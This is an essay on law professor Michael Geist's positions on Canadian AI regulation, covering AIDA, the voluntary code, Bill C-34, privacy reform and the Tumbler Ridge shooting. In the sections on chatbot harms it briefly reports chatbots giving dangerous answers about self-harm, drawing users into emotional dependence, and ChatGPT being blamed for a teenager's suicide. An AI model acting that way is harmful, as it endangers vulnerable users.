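# Michael Geist on AI regulation: process, concrete harms and innovation

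## Who Michael Geist is and which Canadian AI proposals he has judged

Michael Geist is a Canadian law professor who writes about the regulation of the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law at the University of Ottawa. According to mesh conference's *About Dr. Michael Geist*, a speaker biography, he has also been a regular columnist for newspapers including *The Globe and Mail* and the *Toronto Star*, and he created and hosts the technology podcast *Law Bytes*. He comments on new bills on his blog, often within days, and parliamentary committees regularly call him as a witness. In March 2026 he appeared before the House of Commons industry committee with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On 1 December 2026 he appeared before the heritage committee, speaking only for himself, and he posted his opening remarks the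 next day as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

Geist wants Canada to regulate AI. He objects to rushed or vague bills, closed-door consultations, outright bans, requirements that companies monitor their users, and rules that would drive AI development out of the country. He proposes an AI Transparency Act that would require AI companies to disclose their safety policies, the works they train on, and the demands governments make of them. His policy agenda is easier to find than any argument by him about the risk of catastrophe from very capable AI.

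Geist has developed most of these views in response to particular Canadian proposals, and his complaints are hard to follow without knowing what each proposal contained and how far it got.

### How a federal bill passes, and what framework legislation is

A federal bill must pass both houses of Parliament. The official record of Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), one of the bills Geist has judged, lists the House of Commons steps as first reading, second reading, consideration in committee, report stage and third reading. First reading only introduces the text. At second reading, members of Parliament (MPs) debate the bill's general purpose and vote on whether to proceed with it. The Senate holds three readings of its own, usually with another committee study, and royal assent then makes the bill law.

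Outsiders get a hearing at the committee stage. Each House committee is a small group of MPs from the main parties that covers a particular field, such as industry or heritage. The members call witnesses and read written briefs, then go through the bill clause by clause, vote on amendments and send the result back to the full House. A witness like Geist can suggest wording, but only MPs can vote on it, and a majority government can normally defeat any amendment its minister dislikes.

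Prorogation ends a session of Parliament on the prime minister's advice, and government bills that have not passed by then lapse. A government that still wants them generally has to start again.

A committee can also find that much of the law is missing from the bill in front of it. Framework legislation sets general duties and leaves most of the detail to regulations, which the cabinet or a regulator makes later. A decent reason to write technology law this way is that a government can change a regulation without taking a new bill through both houses. But MPs cannot amend rules that haven't been written, and a company reading the bill may not be able to tell whether the law will apply to it.

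The two main bills in this history, AIDA and Bill C-34, both leave key decisions for later. Geist counted 50 such decisions in Bill C-34, 19 left to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that does not yet exist. Government MPs have defended this choice. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports with some disbelief that one of them told the House that settling every issue in the text would make the bill 1,500 pages long.

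### Bill C-27 and AIDA, 2022 to 2025

The government tabled Bill C-27, which combined three proposed statutes, in June 2022. One would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses, and another would have set up a tribunal for privacy cases. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was Canada's first attempt at a general law on AI.

AIDA's main duties would have fallen on people who develop, provide or operate "high-impact" AI systems. Attard-Frost, a University of Toronto researcher on AI governance, writes in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025) that they would have had to assess and reduce their systems' risks, keep records, and disclose key information about how the systems work. Breaking these rules could have brought monetary penalties, and the bill would also have created criminal offences.

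The bill's effect therefore depended on the meaning of "high-impact", but the 2022 text left the criteria to regulations. A bank that used software to screen loan applications, or a hospital that used it to decide which patients to see first, might have guessed that its system would count, but neither they nor the MPs voting on the bill could have confirmed this from the text.

The bill's approach to enforcement was also unusual. Unlike Canada's privacy commissioner, who is independent, the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have worked under the industry minister, whose department is also responsible for helping Canadian technology companies grow. Many critics wanted the commissioner to be outside the department.

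The House sent Bill C-27 to its industry and technology committee, which began its study in April 2023. The committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs, by Attard-Frost's count. Many submissions called the duties vague or too weak. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the bill rebuilt around human, labour and privacy rights. Groups representing writers, directors and composers thought it did little to protect creative workers from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations on the draft. Geist also criticized the bill.

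In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that made the bill's scope, duties and enforcement powers more specific. The Canadian Union of Public Employees asked for time to study the changes and still called the result "a deeply flawed legislative framework". The bill stayed in committee throughout 2024 and died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Attard-Frost, a critic of AIDA, blames its failure on the unclear text, the narrow consultation and a government that was falling apart. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Prorogation would have killed a well-drafted bill too, but the committee had already had the amendments for more than a year, so the bill was in trouble before then.

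### The voluntary code, 2023

While the committee was studying AIDA, the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), prepared a code of practice for generative AI that companies could adopt voluntarily until AIDA came into force. It opened a consultation on the code in early August 2023. *What We Heard*, ISED's report on the consultation, describes seven roundtables between 10 August and 15 September, 24 written submissions, and feedback from 92 groups and individuals in all. It lists Geist as a participant, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, several banks and the Privacy Commissioner's office.

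The participants disagreed about almost every question that a later statute would also have to settle. Some wanted the code to cover only "frontier systems", those more capable than the current generation, while others would have limited it to uses such as health care, where mistakes do more harm. Small companies worried about measures such as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Some participants wanted developers to disclose their training datasets so that academics and other outsiders could spot risks. Others replied that disclosure would give away intellectual property or invite lawsuits. Some also doubted that companies would keep to a voluntary code.

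The government published the finished code in September 2023. Companies that signed it made commitments on safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and related matters, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The code was meant as an interim measure until AIDA took effect. When AIDA died, Canada was left with voluntary commitments on generative AI and no AI statute to back them.

### A new minister and a national strategy, 2025 and 2026

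In January 2025 Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win the coming election and regulate AI more lightly, stepping in only for specific high-risk uses. The Liberals stayed in office under Mark Carney, but they still took the lighter approach.

In May 2025, Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. That autumn, Solomon ran a 30-day public consultation, which the government called a "sprint", to prepare a national AI strategy. Geist (2025) made a brief submission. In the same period, he testified to the heritage committee, which was studying AI's effects on the creative industries, and found MPs asking about many of the same issues, including transparency and how to handle conflicting policy goals. At the end of the year, the notes to Law Bytes' *Episode 254* (2025) listed AI regulation, privacy reform and online harms as areas where government bills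 had come to an end.

Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, which also died in January 2025, would have made social media services accountable for harmful content. It expressly excluded private communications and did not require services to monitor their users proactively. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but had not told the police. Some people then proposed extending a revived version of the bill to AI chatbots.

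The government released its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The strategy is a statement of policy, so Parliament does not vote on it and it does not bind companies. It plans no statute specific to AI. The government has put rules that affect AI into bills on other subjects, and it introduced two of these bills within days after releasing the strategy. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, a Canadian Press report, lists the strategy, a social media bill and a privacy bill among the government's moves in the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break.

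### Bill C-34, June to December 2026

Marc Miller, the minister responsible for culture and identity, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) justified the bill by saying that existing laws deal with harm after it has happened and that very little requires online services to prevent it.

The bill puts a legal duty on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, and possibly on pornography sites. Geist calls it a duty to act responsibly, while other commentators call it a duty of care. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), each service must write a digital safety plan that protects children and must satisfy a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Offences would include disobeying the Commission's orders and misleading it. Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the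 Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as $20 million or 5% of the operator's global revenue, whichever is greater.

Most of the public argument has been about another part of the bill, the ban on social media accounts for people under 16. A platform can get an exemption once the Commission approves its safety plan. But the ban can start before the Commission is ready to approve plans, and in the meantime platforms would have to check the ages of adults as well as children. In the October debate, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start making rules.

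After that debate the bill went to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Miller testified on 1 December, and Geist sat on a panel later that afternoon. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, according to MediaPolicy.ca, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the Commission can vet safety plans, and to amend the bill to require those plans to address addictive design and recommender systems (the software that chooses what a user sees next). The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate content, closer to the one in criminal law. Miller has said he would like to add large gaming platforms such as Roblox. He has also said repeatedly that he is open to amendments, though MediaPolicy.ca does not take that promise very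 seriously. The Liberals now have a majority, so an opposition amendment will pass only if he supports it. The bill still has to go through the Senate.

### Privacy reform and AI rules elsewhere

Solomon revived the privacy half of Bill C-27 in a new form on 15 June 2026, when he tabled Bill C-36 to replace the 25-year-old federal privacy law for businesses. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, describe it as a further step in implementing the AI for All strategy. The bill includes rights against automated decision-making, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Those rights would matter to someone refused a loan by a computer, for example. The bill would not make developers assess the risks of their systems in the way AIDA would have.

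Fines under Bill C-36 could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue. The Privacy Commissioner would not enforce them. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* reports that the government plans one new regulator for both privacy and online safety. The same body may therefore judge both a chatbot's safety plan and what its maker does with personal data. Parliament Audit does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030. In mid-September, the bill was waiting for the fall session, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. In late October, in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, Geist (2026) still listed privacy reform among Parliament's digital policy debates.

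AI regulation was on the same list, but the federal government does not seem to have introduced a bill to replace AIDA since. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. Kervin (2026) reports in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* that the province considers it the first framework of its kind in Canada.

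The federal government has put more visible effort into international agreements. In November it joined an AI safety declaration, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* presents as unenforceable. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reports that in early December Carney and Solomon were pressing other countries to set up a "global technology stability board".

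## Why he puts consultation and parliamentary scrutiny before speed

Geist made much the same argument against AIDA in 2023 and against Bill C-34 in 2026. He doesn't set it out in steps, but his posts and testimony supply these premises:

1. When a new technology alarms people, a government feels pressure to "do something", and the bill it produces in a hurry has little content.
2. The missing content then goes into regulations, which MPs neither debate nor vote on.
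3. A law written without real consultation will be a worse law, and people will have less reason to trust it.
4. Whatever Parliament passes will stay in force for decades.

He concludes that a government with a bad bill should start again instead of hurrying it through.

If laws last for decades, as Geist claims, MPs cannot count on passing a thin bill now and repairing it in a few years. He bases the claim on experience. In *Inside the Hearings on Privacy and AI Reform*, Geist (2023) published his opening statement to the House industry committee that October. He recalled first testifying in March 1999, on the bill that became Canada's privacy law for businesses. He pointed out several of its weaknesses then, but did not realize how long MPs' choices would last. The lesson he drew for AI was to "get it right rather than to get it fast".

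Later in the hearing he told MPs to pick rules they would still be comfortable with in 2035 or even 2040, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #92 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The privacy law required a review every five years. He said Parliament took years to act on the first review and had not held an effective one since.

### The April 2023 post on AIDA

On 18 April 2023 Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, published an open letter urging MPs to support AIDA. When Hemmadi (2023) wrote *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*, the letter's 78 signatories included the heads of several technology companies, some professors, and Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director. The signatories called the bill "directionally sound" and said the committee could improve it. They saw the bill's reliance on later regulations as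 a strength, because regulations could change as the technology did, and warned of long delays if the parties didn't move the bill forward before the summer.

Geist replied in a blog post the same month. He thought the government should start again on the bill, as if pressing ChatGPT's "regenerate response" button. He respected the signatories and agreed that Canada needed AI rules, but said AIDA did not provide any. The bill contained so little detail that the government had issued a companion document to explain its intentions. Geist welcomed the document but did not accept it as a substitute for good legislation.

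Geist spends much of the post arguing that there was too little time before the summer for Bill C-27's remaining stages in both houses. The House had at most 43 sitting days left. The bill was really three bills, and he expected the privacy part alone to need months of hearings. Committee witnesses typically get five minutes for an opening statement, and he asked whether someone who knew about both privacy and AI should use that time to fix the privacy bill, the tribunal or the AI bill.

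Geist would have preferred to scrap AIDA, make privacy reform the urgent priority, and start over on AI with a public consultation. The consultation would cover what the law should prioritize, which principles should underlie it, who should administer it and how it could keep up with the technology. If the government insisted on keeping all three parts of the bill, he wanted the ethics committee to take privacy and the industry committee to take AI.

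Geist was right about the calendar, as the committee's hearings did not get going until the autumn. By the time he testified on 26 October, the government had promised a major overhaul of the AI part but had not produced the text. He spent nearly all of his five minutes on privacy, which supported his point about the format. In the questions afterwards, he advised the committee to shelve the AI part or study it separately, according to openparliament.ca's transcript. Brian Masse, a New Democrat MP, pointed out that the House would at least vote on the AI part separately.

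Geist's post is less convincing on the letter's main argument for framework legislation, which is that such legislation is adaptable. He objected that the regulations would take years, but he didn't explain how a fuller statute would keep pace. He left that question to the consultation.

Government MPs also disputed the claim that nobody had been consulted. Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull told the committee that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations, according to openparliament.ca. Brenda McPhail of McMaster University had testified alongside Geist that the bill received virtually no public consultation before the government tabled it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). Both statements can be true, because a department can hold hundreds of meetings with people it has chosen, or hold them after the bill is written, without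 asking the public what the bill should do. Turnbull's figure therefore doesn't refute Geist's own complaint that AIDA had never had a *full public* consultation.

In April 2024, a group of other critics went further than Geist, arguing that the process had left AIDA without "democratic legitimacy" (ICLMG, *AIDA joint letter*, 2024). The group, made up of organizations and experts, asked the government to withdraw it. Geist had reached the same conclusion a year earlier for more practical reasons, citing the number of sitting days and the details missing from the text.

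### The 2023 code and the 2025 sprint

Geist had a fairly clear idea of what makes a consultation a sham before Canada had any AI bill. When the government released its online harms plans in July 2021, he called the process a "non-consultation" in *Picking Up Where Bill C-10 Left Off* (Geist, 2021). The government had described what it meant to do and asked few questions about it.

In August 2023 he made a similar complaint about the voluntary code for generative AI. The industry department had begun holding round tables without formally announcing them. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI* that concern spread after Geist tweeted about the process. In October he told MPs that the government had prepared the code "privately, in secret, over the summer" and then rushed it out with almost no public discussion.

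"In secret" is too strong for most of that period. On 16 August, a few days after the tweet, the government published its draft and opened a public consultation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI (Code of Practice)*. Geist took part. His criticism of the rush was better supported, because the government announced the finished code the same month the comment period closed.

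The 2025 "sprint" on the national AI strategy was open to everyone from the start. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) reports over 11,300 public respondents, while Geist has said "10,000 or so". The government also appointed a task force, whose members wrote 32 reports. It then used four AI models to sort the submissions and find common themes, and published a summary in early February 2026.

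Geist tested the government's summary of the experts' advice by giving all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity. The results, which he describes in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), differed from the summary in several places. The experts thought Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into products and large companies, whereas the summary listed research, adoption and other areas as parallel priorities. Some experts complained that government grants protected firms from competition, and wanted the government to buy their products instead. Geist found nothing on this in the summary. On regulation, the government reported general agreement on the importance of trust, but some experts wanted laws soon, while others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage.

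A weakness of his test is that Geist asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement as well as the main themes, whereas the government had used its models to look for *common* themes, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. But the disagreement about regulation was real, as the examples in Hemmadi (2026), *Canada’s AI task force is split*, show. Daniel Debow, who chairs the group Build Canada, told the government to avoid new regulations, while Doyin Adeyemi, a student of law and management, wanted outright prohibitions on uses such as real-time biometric surveillance.

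Geist has offered less evidence for his claim that the government also misreported the public's answers. Teresa Scassa, his colleague at the University of Ottawa, provides some in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, where she noted that respondents had asked for "meaningful regulation" and penalties, while the government's conclusions mentioned only clearer and more streamlined rules. She also credited the government with publishing the raw data and the experts' reports, which Geist needed to check its summary. Scassa was concerned that the government had left out the public's demand for regulation, whereas the disagreements Geist wanted restored to the summary included experts' warnings against too much regulation.

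In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) for 23 March, Conservative MP Michael Guglielmin, speaking to Geist, uses the phrase "consultation theatre" to describe Geist's view of the sprint. The phrase, which people sometimes attribute to Geist himself, suggests that the government had chosen the outcome in advance. Geist's answer was milder. He praised the release of the data, but said that a consultation needs more than 30 days and complained that the "what we heard" reports felt like "what we want you to think we heard".

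Many of the experts thought Canada was moving too slowly, and Geist criticized the government for toning down that view. He is cautious about lawmaking but seems happy for the government to buy software or approve funding faster.

### Bill C-34 and the Digital Safety Commission

Bill C-34 settles more than AIDA did. For example, it lists seven kinds of harmful content and sets the maximum fines and the age limit. But Geist counts 50 decisions that the bill leaves open, and in *The Law to Be Named Later* (2026) he argues that many of them are not minor.

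His best example is the bill's coverage of social media services. It currently covers none, because the cabinet must first decide what types of service count, how many users each needs and how to count them. The cabinet must then name the services or classes of service to which the ban applies, and the bill gives no criteria for choosing them. The Commission decides whether a method of checking ages is good enough. A platform that wants an exemption must meet criteria that the cabinet will write and the Commission will supplement with guidelines.

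Some rules that look fixed can also change. Platforms must remove certain content within 24 hours, but the cabinet can substitute another period. The bill says it doesn't require services to search their users' content proactively, but the Commission can order them to use technology that blocks uploads of material that sexually victimizes children.

Geist also objects to how much one body will do. He points out in *Everything All At Once* that the Commission will write and enforce rules, decide which platforms escape the ban, handle complaints, conduct audits and impose fines. The failed Bill C-63 would have divided the work among three bodies. Until at least two other members are in office, the new Commission's chair can exercise all of its powers alone. Geist calls the bill a "trust us" bet. iPhone in Canada's *Canada’s Kids Social Media Ban Hides a Bigger Secret* (2026) turned his analysis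 into a headline about one person controlling the entire internet, which is much more than he has claimed.

Geist compares the Commission to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, which also makes rules and enforces them, so the arrangement is not especially unusual. The bill requires the Commission to publish its draft regulations for public comment. The Commission must also consult the Privacy Commissioner first on age checks and several other sensitive matters. Members of the public could respond to the exact wording of a proposed rule, which is arguably a better chance to be heard than five minutes before a committee. Geist mentions these requirements, but mainly as reasons the law will take years to implement.

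The Commission's regulations could therefore receive the consultation Geist wants, but MPs still wouldn't vote on them or on the cabinet's decisions about which services to cover. Maanit Zemel, a Toronto internet lawyer who shares Geist's exasperation, calls the bill "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future" in Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids*.

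Geist also thinks that a narrower bill would pass sooner. Bill C-63 combined platform rules that most experts supported with changes to hate-speech law that many people opposed. The argument over speech delayed the whole bill, and the government agreed to split it too late for it to pass. He predicted that Bill C-34, with its ban, age checks and chatbot rules, would also face long delays. So far it has moved quickly, with committee hearings beginning about five months after the government tabled it, compared with about sixteen months for AIDA. The Liberals' majority surely helps, and a simpler bill might have moved faster still, but his prediction looks more accurate for implementation than for passage through the House.

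### Independent oversight and industry influence

Geist has said little about who should enforce an AI law. In his October 2023 statement, he listed "the need for independent enforcement" among concerns about AIDA without elaborating. He also asked for better oversight and audits, but he was talking about privacy.

Other critics argued that the industry department had conflicting roles. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, made this argument to the committee in February 2024, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*. She also wanted the AI commissioner to be able to impose penalties. Geist's one clause suggests he would agree but doesn't give his reasons.

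His worry about the Digital Safety Commission is instead that it would have too many jobs, which even complete independence from ministers would not fix. Independence may even make his complaint worse, since MPs would have less control over a body making decisions he thinks they should have made.

He has said more about industry influence, though again mostly about privacy. He told the committee in 2023 that the playing field is "always tilted in favour of business". Companies, unlike most Canadians, can afford to challenge the law, individual complaints and the Privacy Commissioner. He also warned MPs about businesses that predict disaster if Parliament legislates. He had heard the same prediction in the 1990s, and he thought companies had adapted to privacy rules and often benefited from them.

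Geist worried that the 2025 AI task force was "missing too many voices" and had too little time, but he did not accuse industry of capturing it. Scassa called its membership "skewed towards industry voices" in an email quoted by CKOM, a Saskatoon radio station. Civil society groups said in an open letter that industry interests dominated the whole process. After reading the task force's reports, Geist still wanted more perspectives, but he praised the members for taking the job seriously and giving candid advice.

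### The case for going faster

Bengio gave the committee the clearest argument for speed in February 2024. He thought that AI with human-level abilities might be only years away, and that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was "better than no law". He expected the regulations to take about two years, so he asked for some duties that would apply as soon as the bill passed. Developers of the most capable systems would have to register them with the government and report their safety measures. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI research strategy at the research organization CIFAR, also put speed first among her priorities.

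Two years later, Geist sat on a panel with Bengio and warned again about the pressure to do something quickly. Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal MP, asked Bengio how to reconcile such caution with forecasts of major job losses within about five years. "I think we need to go faster," Bengio said, and admitted that he didn't know how. He pointed to how fast governments had responded to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. These examples show that governments can act fast, but much of what they did in those emergencies was temporary, whereas Geist is concerned about statutes that remain in force for a generation.

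Still, waiting has had a downside. In 2023 the government expected to need at least two years after AIDA passed to write the regulations. If Parliament had passed the bill that summer, binding rules could have arrived in the second half of 2025. Instead, Canada reached December 2026 without an AI statute. Nobody can say how much protection it lost, because nobody knows what the regulations would have contained. Geist criticizes the bill for that uncertainty, but it gives little reason to think the loss was small.

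The history of the privacy law also supports him less than he suggests. If Parliament returns to a subject only once in twenty years, MPs have good reason to get the statute right, but also to leave technical detail to regulations, which a regulator can correct long before Parliament would amend the statute.

Starting again also depends on the government coming back with something better. Geist told MPs in 2023 that bills like C-27 win few votes and so tend to be delayed. The government ignored his advice to split off AIDA, so he isn't to blame for AIDA's death in 2025. But the government then ran a 30-day sprint and produced a strategy with no AI statute, and the privacy reform he wanted first still hasn't passed.

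Geist (2026) complains in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the June strategy spends freely and puts off "many of the hard policy choices". He accepts the decision not to copy the EU's law, but finds the lack of clear transparency requirements hard to understand. He adds that new privacy and online safety laws won't cover some risks, such as those from automated hiring or police use of AI. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that he simply favours delay, since he objects both to AIDA leaving the difficult decisions to future regulations and to the strategy leaving them to future policy.

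Geist's argument doesn't fully answer Bengio, who would rather have a flawed law in the meantime. A short statute that took effect at once might satisfy both of them. Bengio has proposed a registry and Geist an AI Transparency Act, and either could be enacted that way. At the March 2026 hearing, Bengio's first recommendation was also for transparency, about how companies manage the risks of their systems, but he also wanted companies to show that those systems would not cause foreseeable harm. A bill that required this would have to define which systems it covered and what counted as adequate proof, and AIDA's drafters had left such questions to the regulations.

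## Which harms he wants the law to address, and how

In the spring of 2026, Geist proposed three measures in *Government Has a Choice* as an alternative to banning children from AI chatbots: the AI Transparency Act, a privacy law that covers what AI systems work out about people, and an enforceable duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly.

He is mostly concerned with harms that people already face. Chatbots can give bad medical information, respond dangerously to someone considering suicide, or draw users into intense emotional relationships. He mentions Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT for his suicide.

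Geist also considers the harm that regulation can do. In October 2025 he complained to the heritage committee that debates too often treat new technology as a threat, and asked for an analysis of the risks of the policy response as well. This concern is why so much of his writing on chatbot safety is about surveillance, which he sees as a likely result of careless safety rules.

### The AI Transparency Act

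Geist (2026), in *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, gave senators the clearest version of the Act in April. AI companies would have to:

1. publish their policies on user safety, including the standard for doing more than flagging content or banning a user;
2. disclose which works are in their large language models (the systems behind chatbots), so that creators can ask for the removal of their own;
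3. publish annual reports on the demands that governments and police make about users or content.

The first duty would also cover how a company handles conversations about self-harm and what age limits it sets. Companies already publish some of this. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18, and OpenAI accepts 13-year-olds with a parent's consent. Geist wants companies to disclose how these policies work in practice, so that MPs know what companies already do before legislating.

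The third duty has changed a little since March, when Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, asked for the total number of disclosures to government or law enforcement, which would include those a company made on its own initiative. The April wording covers only demands *from* the authorities, so a company that volunteered information about 500 users might not have to publish that number. He probably didn't intend the gap, but anyone drafting the bill would need to close it.

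In July the government opened a consultation on AI transparency. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five areas for possible action: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI, providing consistent information about systems' capabilities and limits, tracking serious incidents, and tracking AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Geist's *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) comments on all five, but he built his proposed Act on the same three duties as before, none of which is about incidents or agents.

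A company could comply with a disclosure law by publishing a bad policy. Geist responds that transparency should be the starting point, and that the other two measures should limit what companies do.

### Privacy law and what AI infers

Privacy law has traditionally focused on the information that organizations collect. Geist thinks it must also address what AI can infer. He told senators in April that the threat from AI is "what it figures out," as opposed to what it learns.

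Suppose a hospital releases patient records without names, and one describes a 43-year-old woman who broke her hip in a ski race. A local news story lists the racers, and someone's social media post mentions surgery. Each piece of information is fairly harmless on its own, but together they could identify her. A determined person could already connect them, and an AI system could do it faster and for thousands of records.

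Geist would give Canadian developers some flexibility to train AI with personal information, noting that Japan, the UK and the EU are loosening their rules on this. In return, he wants new controls on outputs, including "inference auditing". He didn't explain the term to the senators. Presumably an auditor would test whether a system can identify people from data that is supposed to be anonymous. But the result would depend on what other data the system could access, so a system that passed one audit might fail a later one if it gained access to more data.

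Flexibility on inputs also has a drawback. Colin Bennett, a political scientist who testified beside Geist in March, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology about Clearview AI, which collected images from the internet for facial recognition systems used by police. Clearview could identify strangers only because it had first gathered their photos, so loose rules on collection would have removed the best chance to stop it.

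Bill C-36 deals with part of the problem. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic, the bill lets companies strip identifying details from personal information and use the result for internal research and development, but still regulates the de-identified data. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that the bill doesn't meaningfully address well-documented AI harms and that many of its supposed benefits are already law.

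### What users type and what the system answers

For chatbots, Geist draws a different line, between the user's prompts (inputs) and the chatbot's answers (outputs). He thinks prompts resemble search queries or private messages, so a law that makes companies monitor and report them would create widespread corporate surveillance. He sees the answers as the company's product, which the law can reasonably require to be safe.

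His proposed duty to act responsibly would therefore apply mainly to outputs, covering accuracy, responses about self-harm, and design that encourages emotional dependence. In *Why Social Media and AI Chatbot Bans for Kids Are Bad Policy*, Geist (2026) also wants regulators to require and audit designs suited to different ages. He considers it feasible to give a 10-year-old and a 16-year-old different versions of a chatbot, because it responds to each user's prompts instead of pushing a feed at them.

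The company would still have to know which user was 10. Geist objects to age checks for chatbots because they would require everyone to hand over identification or submit to monitoring, but he doesn't say how age-tiered design would work without them. Parents could set up accounts for their children, or users could state their age. Both are less intrusive, but a child could get around either fairly easily.

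### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy. Human moderators then reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to alert the police, as The Tyee (2026) reports. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical ...". It banned the account but told nobody. About eight months later, the shooter killed eight people.

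If the law had required OpenAI to report dangerous users, the outcome would have depended on the reporting threshold. Under the company's existing standard, it still would not have reported the conversations. Under a lower threshold, it would have sent them to the police, who might or might not have prevented an attack eight months away. OpenAI told ministers that it would have reported the messages under its new protocols, according to The Logic. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a consistent national threshold. Emily Laidlaw thought a reporting provision should be considered but warned against treating it as easy, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reports.

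Geist worries that if such a rule set a low threshold, people who had written something dark but harmless could face police investigations. The same reasoning would also extend to emails, texts and documents stored online. "We'd be reluctant to say that we want Google to actively monitor emails," he says in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He doesn't estimate how many innocent people a given threshold would affect, but a rule limited to explicit plans to kill would presumably affect far fewer than one covering suspicious behaviour in general.

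Under Geist's disclosure rule, OpenAI would have published its standard before the shooting. Ministers or outside experts could have objected to it, but OpenAI could still have kept the conversations to itself. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, reporting them would have been better, but says people should judge the company by its processes and whether it followed them. This test is rather generous when the company wrote the process itself, which is The Tyee's main complaint.

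However, Geist adds that if companies' standards prove too strict, the government should develop uniform requirements that better balance safety and privacy. So although the title of his article suggests a more absolute position, he could end up supporting a legal threshold for reporting, as long as disclosure came first and the threshold wasn't low.

Bill C-34 takes a third approach. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human. Under the bill, ChatGPT would have had to do this with the shooter in June 2025. The interruption might have helped someone undecided, but a person set on violence could have closed the chat window.

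The bill also includes much of Geist's disclosure rule. A company's digital safety plan must state what criteria, "if any", the company uses for notifying the police, and how often it notifies them. A review after five years must consider whether to make reporting mandatory. Geist welcomed this arrangement.

But a service can't interrupt a user who expresses suicidal thoughts unless it detects them, which means checking what every user types. Geist's distinction therefore doesn't hold in its simple form. Even a rule that covered only outputs would have the same problem, because a chatbot's answer about a drug's lethal dose may be fine for a nurse but dangerous for someone who has just said they want to die.

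His comparison with email also has limits, because an email provider delivers a message to someone else, whereas a chatbot has to process the prompt to answer it. If the software responds by referring the user to a crisis line, no other person sees what the user wrote. The privacy loss is much greater when an employee reads the conversation or the company sends it to the police.

It would therefore be better to distinguish detection inside the conversation from disclosure outside it. This would preserve most of what Geist wants to protect and explain why he can accept the crisis duty. It would also raise the question, which he hasn't answered, of how long a company may keep records of who triggered the warning. A list of users who have mentioned suicide is very sensitive even if the police never see it.

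### From the Online Harms Act to Bill C-34

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (March 2026), Geist opposed adding chatbots to a revived version of Bill C-63. In June he called the chatbot duties in Bill C-34 reasonable. These positions are consistent because the two proposals were quite different.

Bill C-63 dealt with harmful content that spreads to a large audience, which a private chat doesn't have. Geist argued that adding chatbots would mean removing the bill's safeguards for private messages and against proactive monitoring, particularly since ministers were then pressing OpenAI to report more users. Bill C-34 instead creates separate duties for chatbot companies and doesn't require reports to the police. It requires companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages self-harm, or manipulates users into an attachment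 that cuts them off from other people. Geist compares these duties to laws in California and New York.

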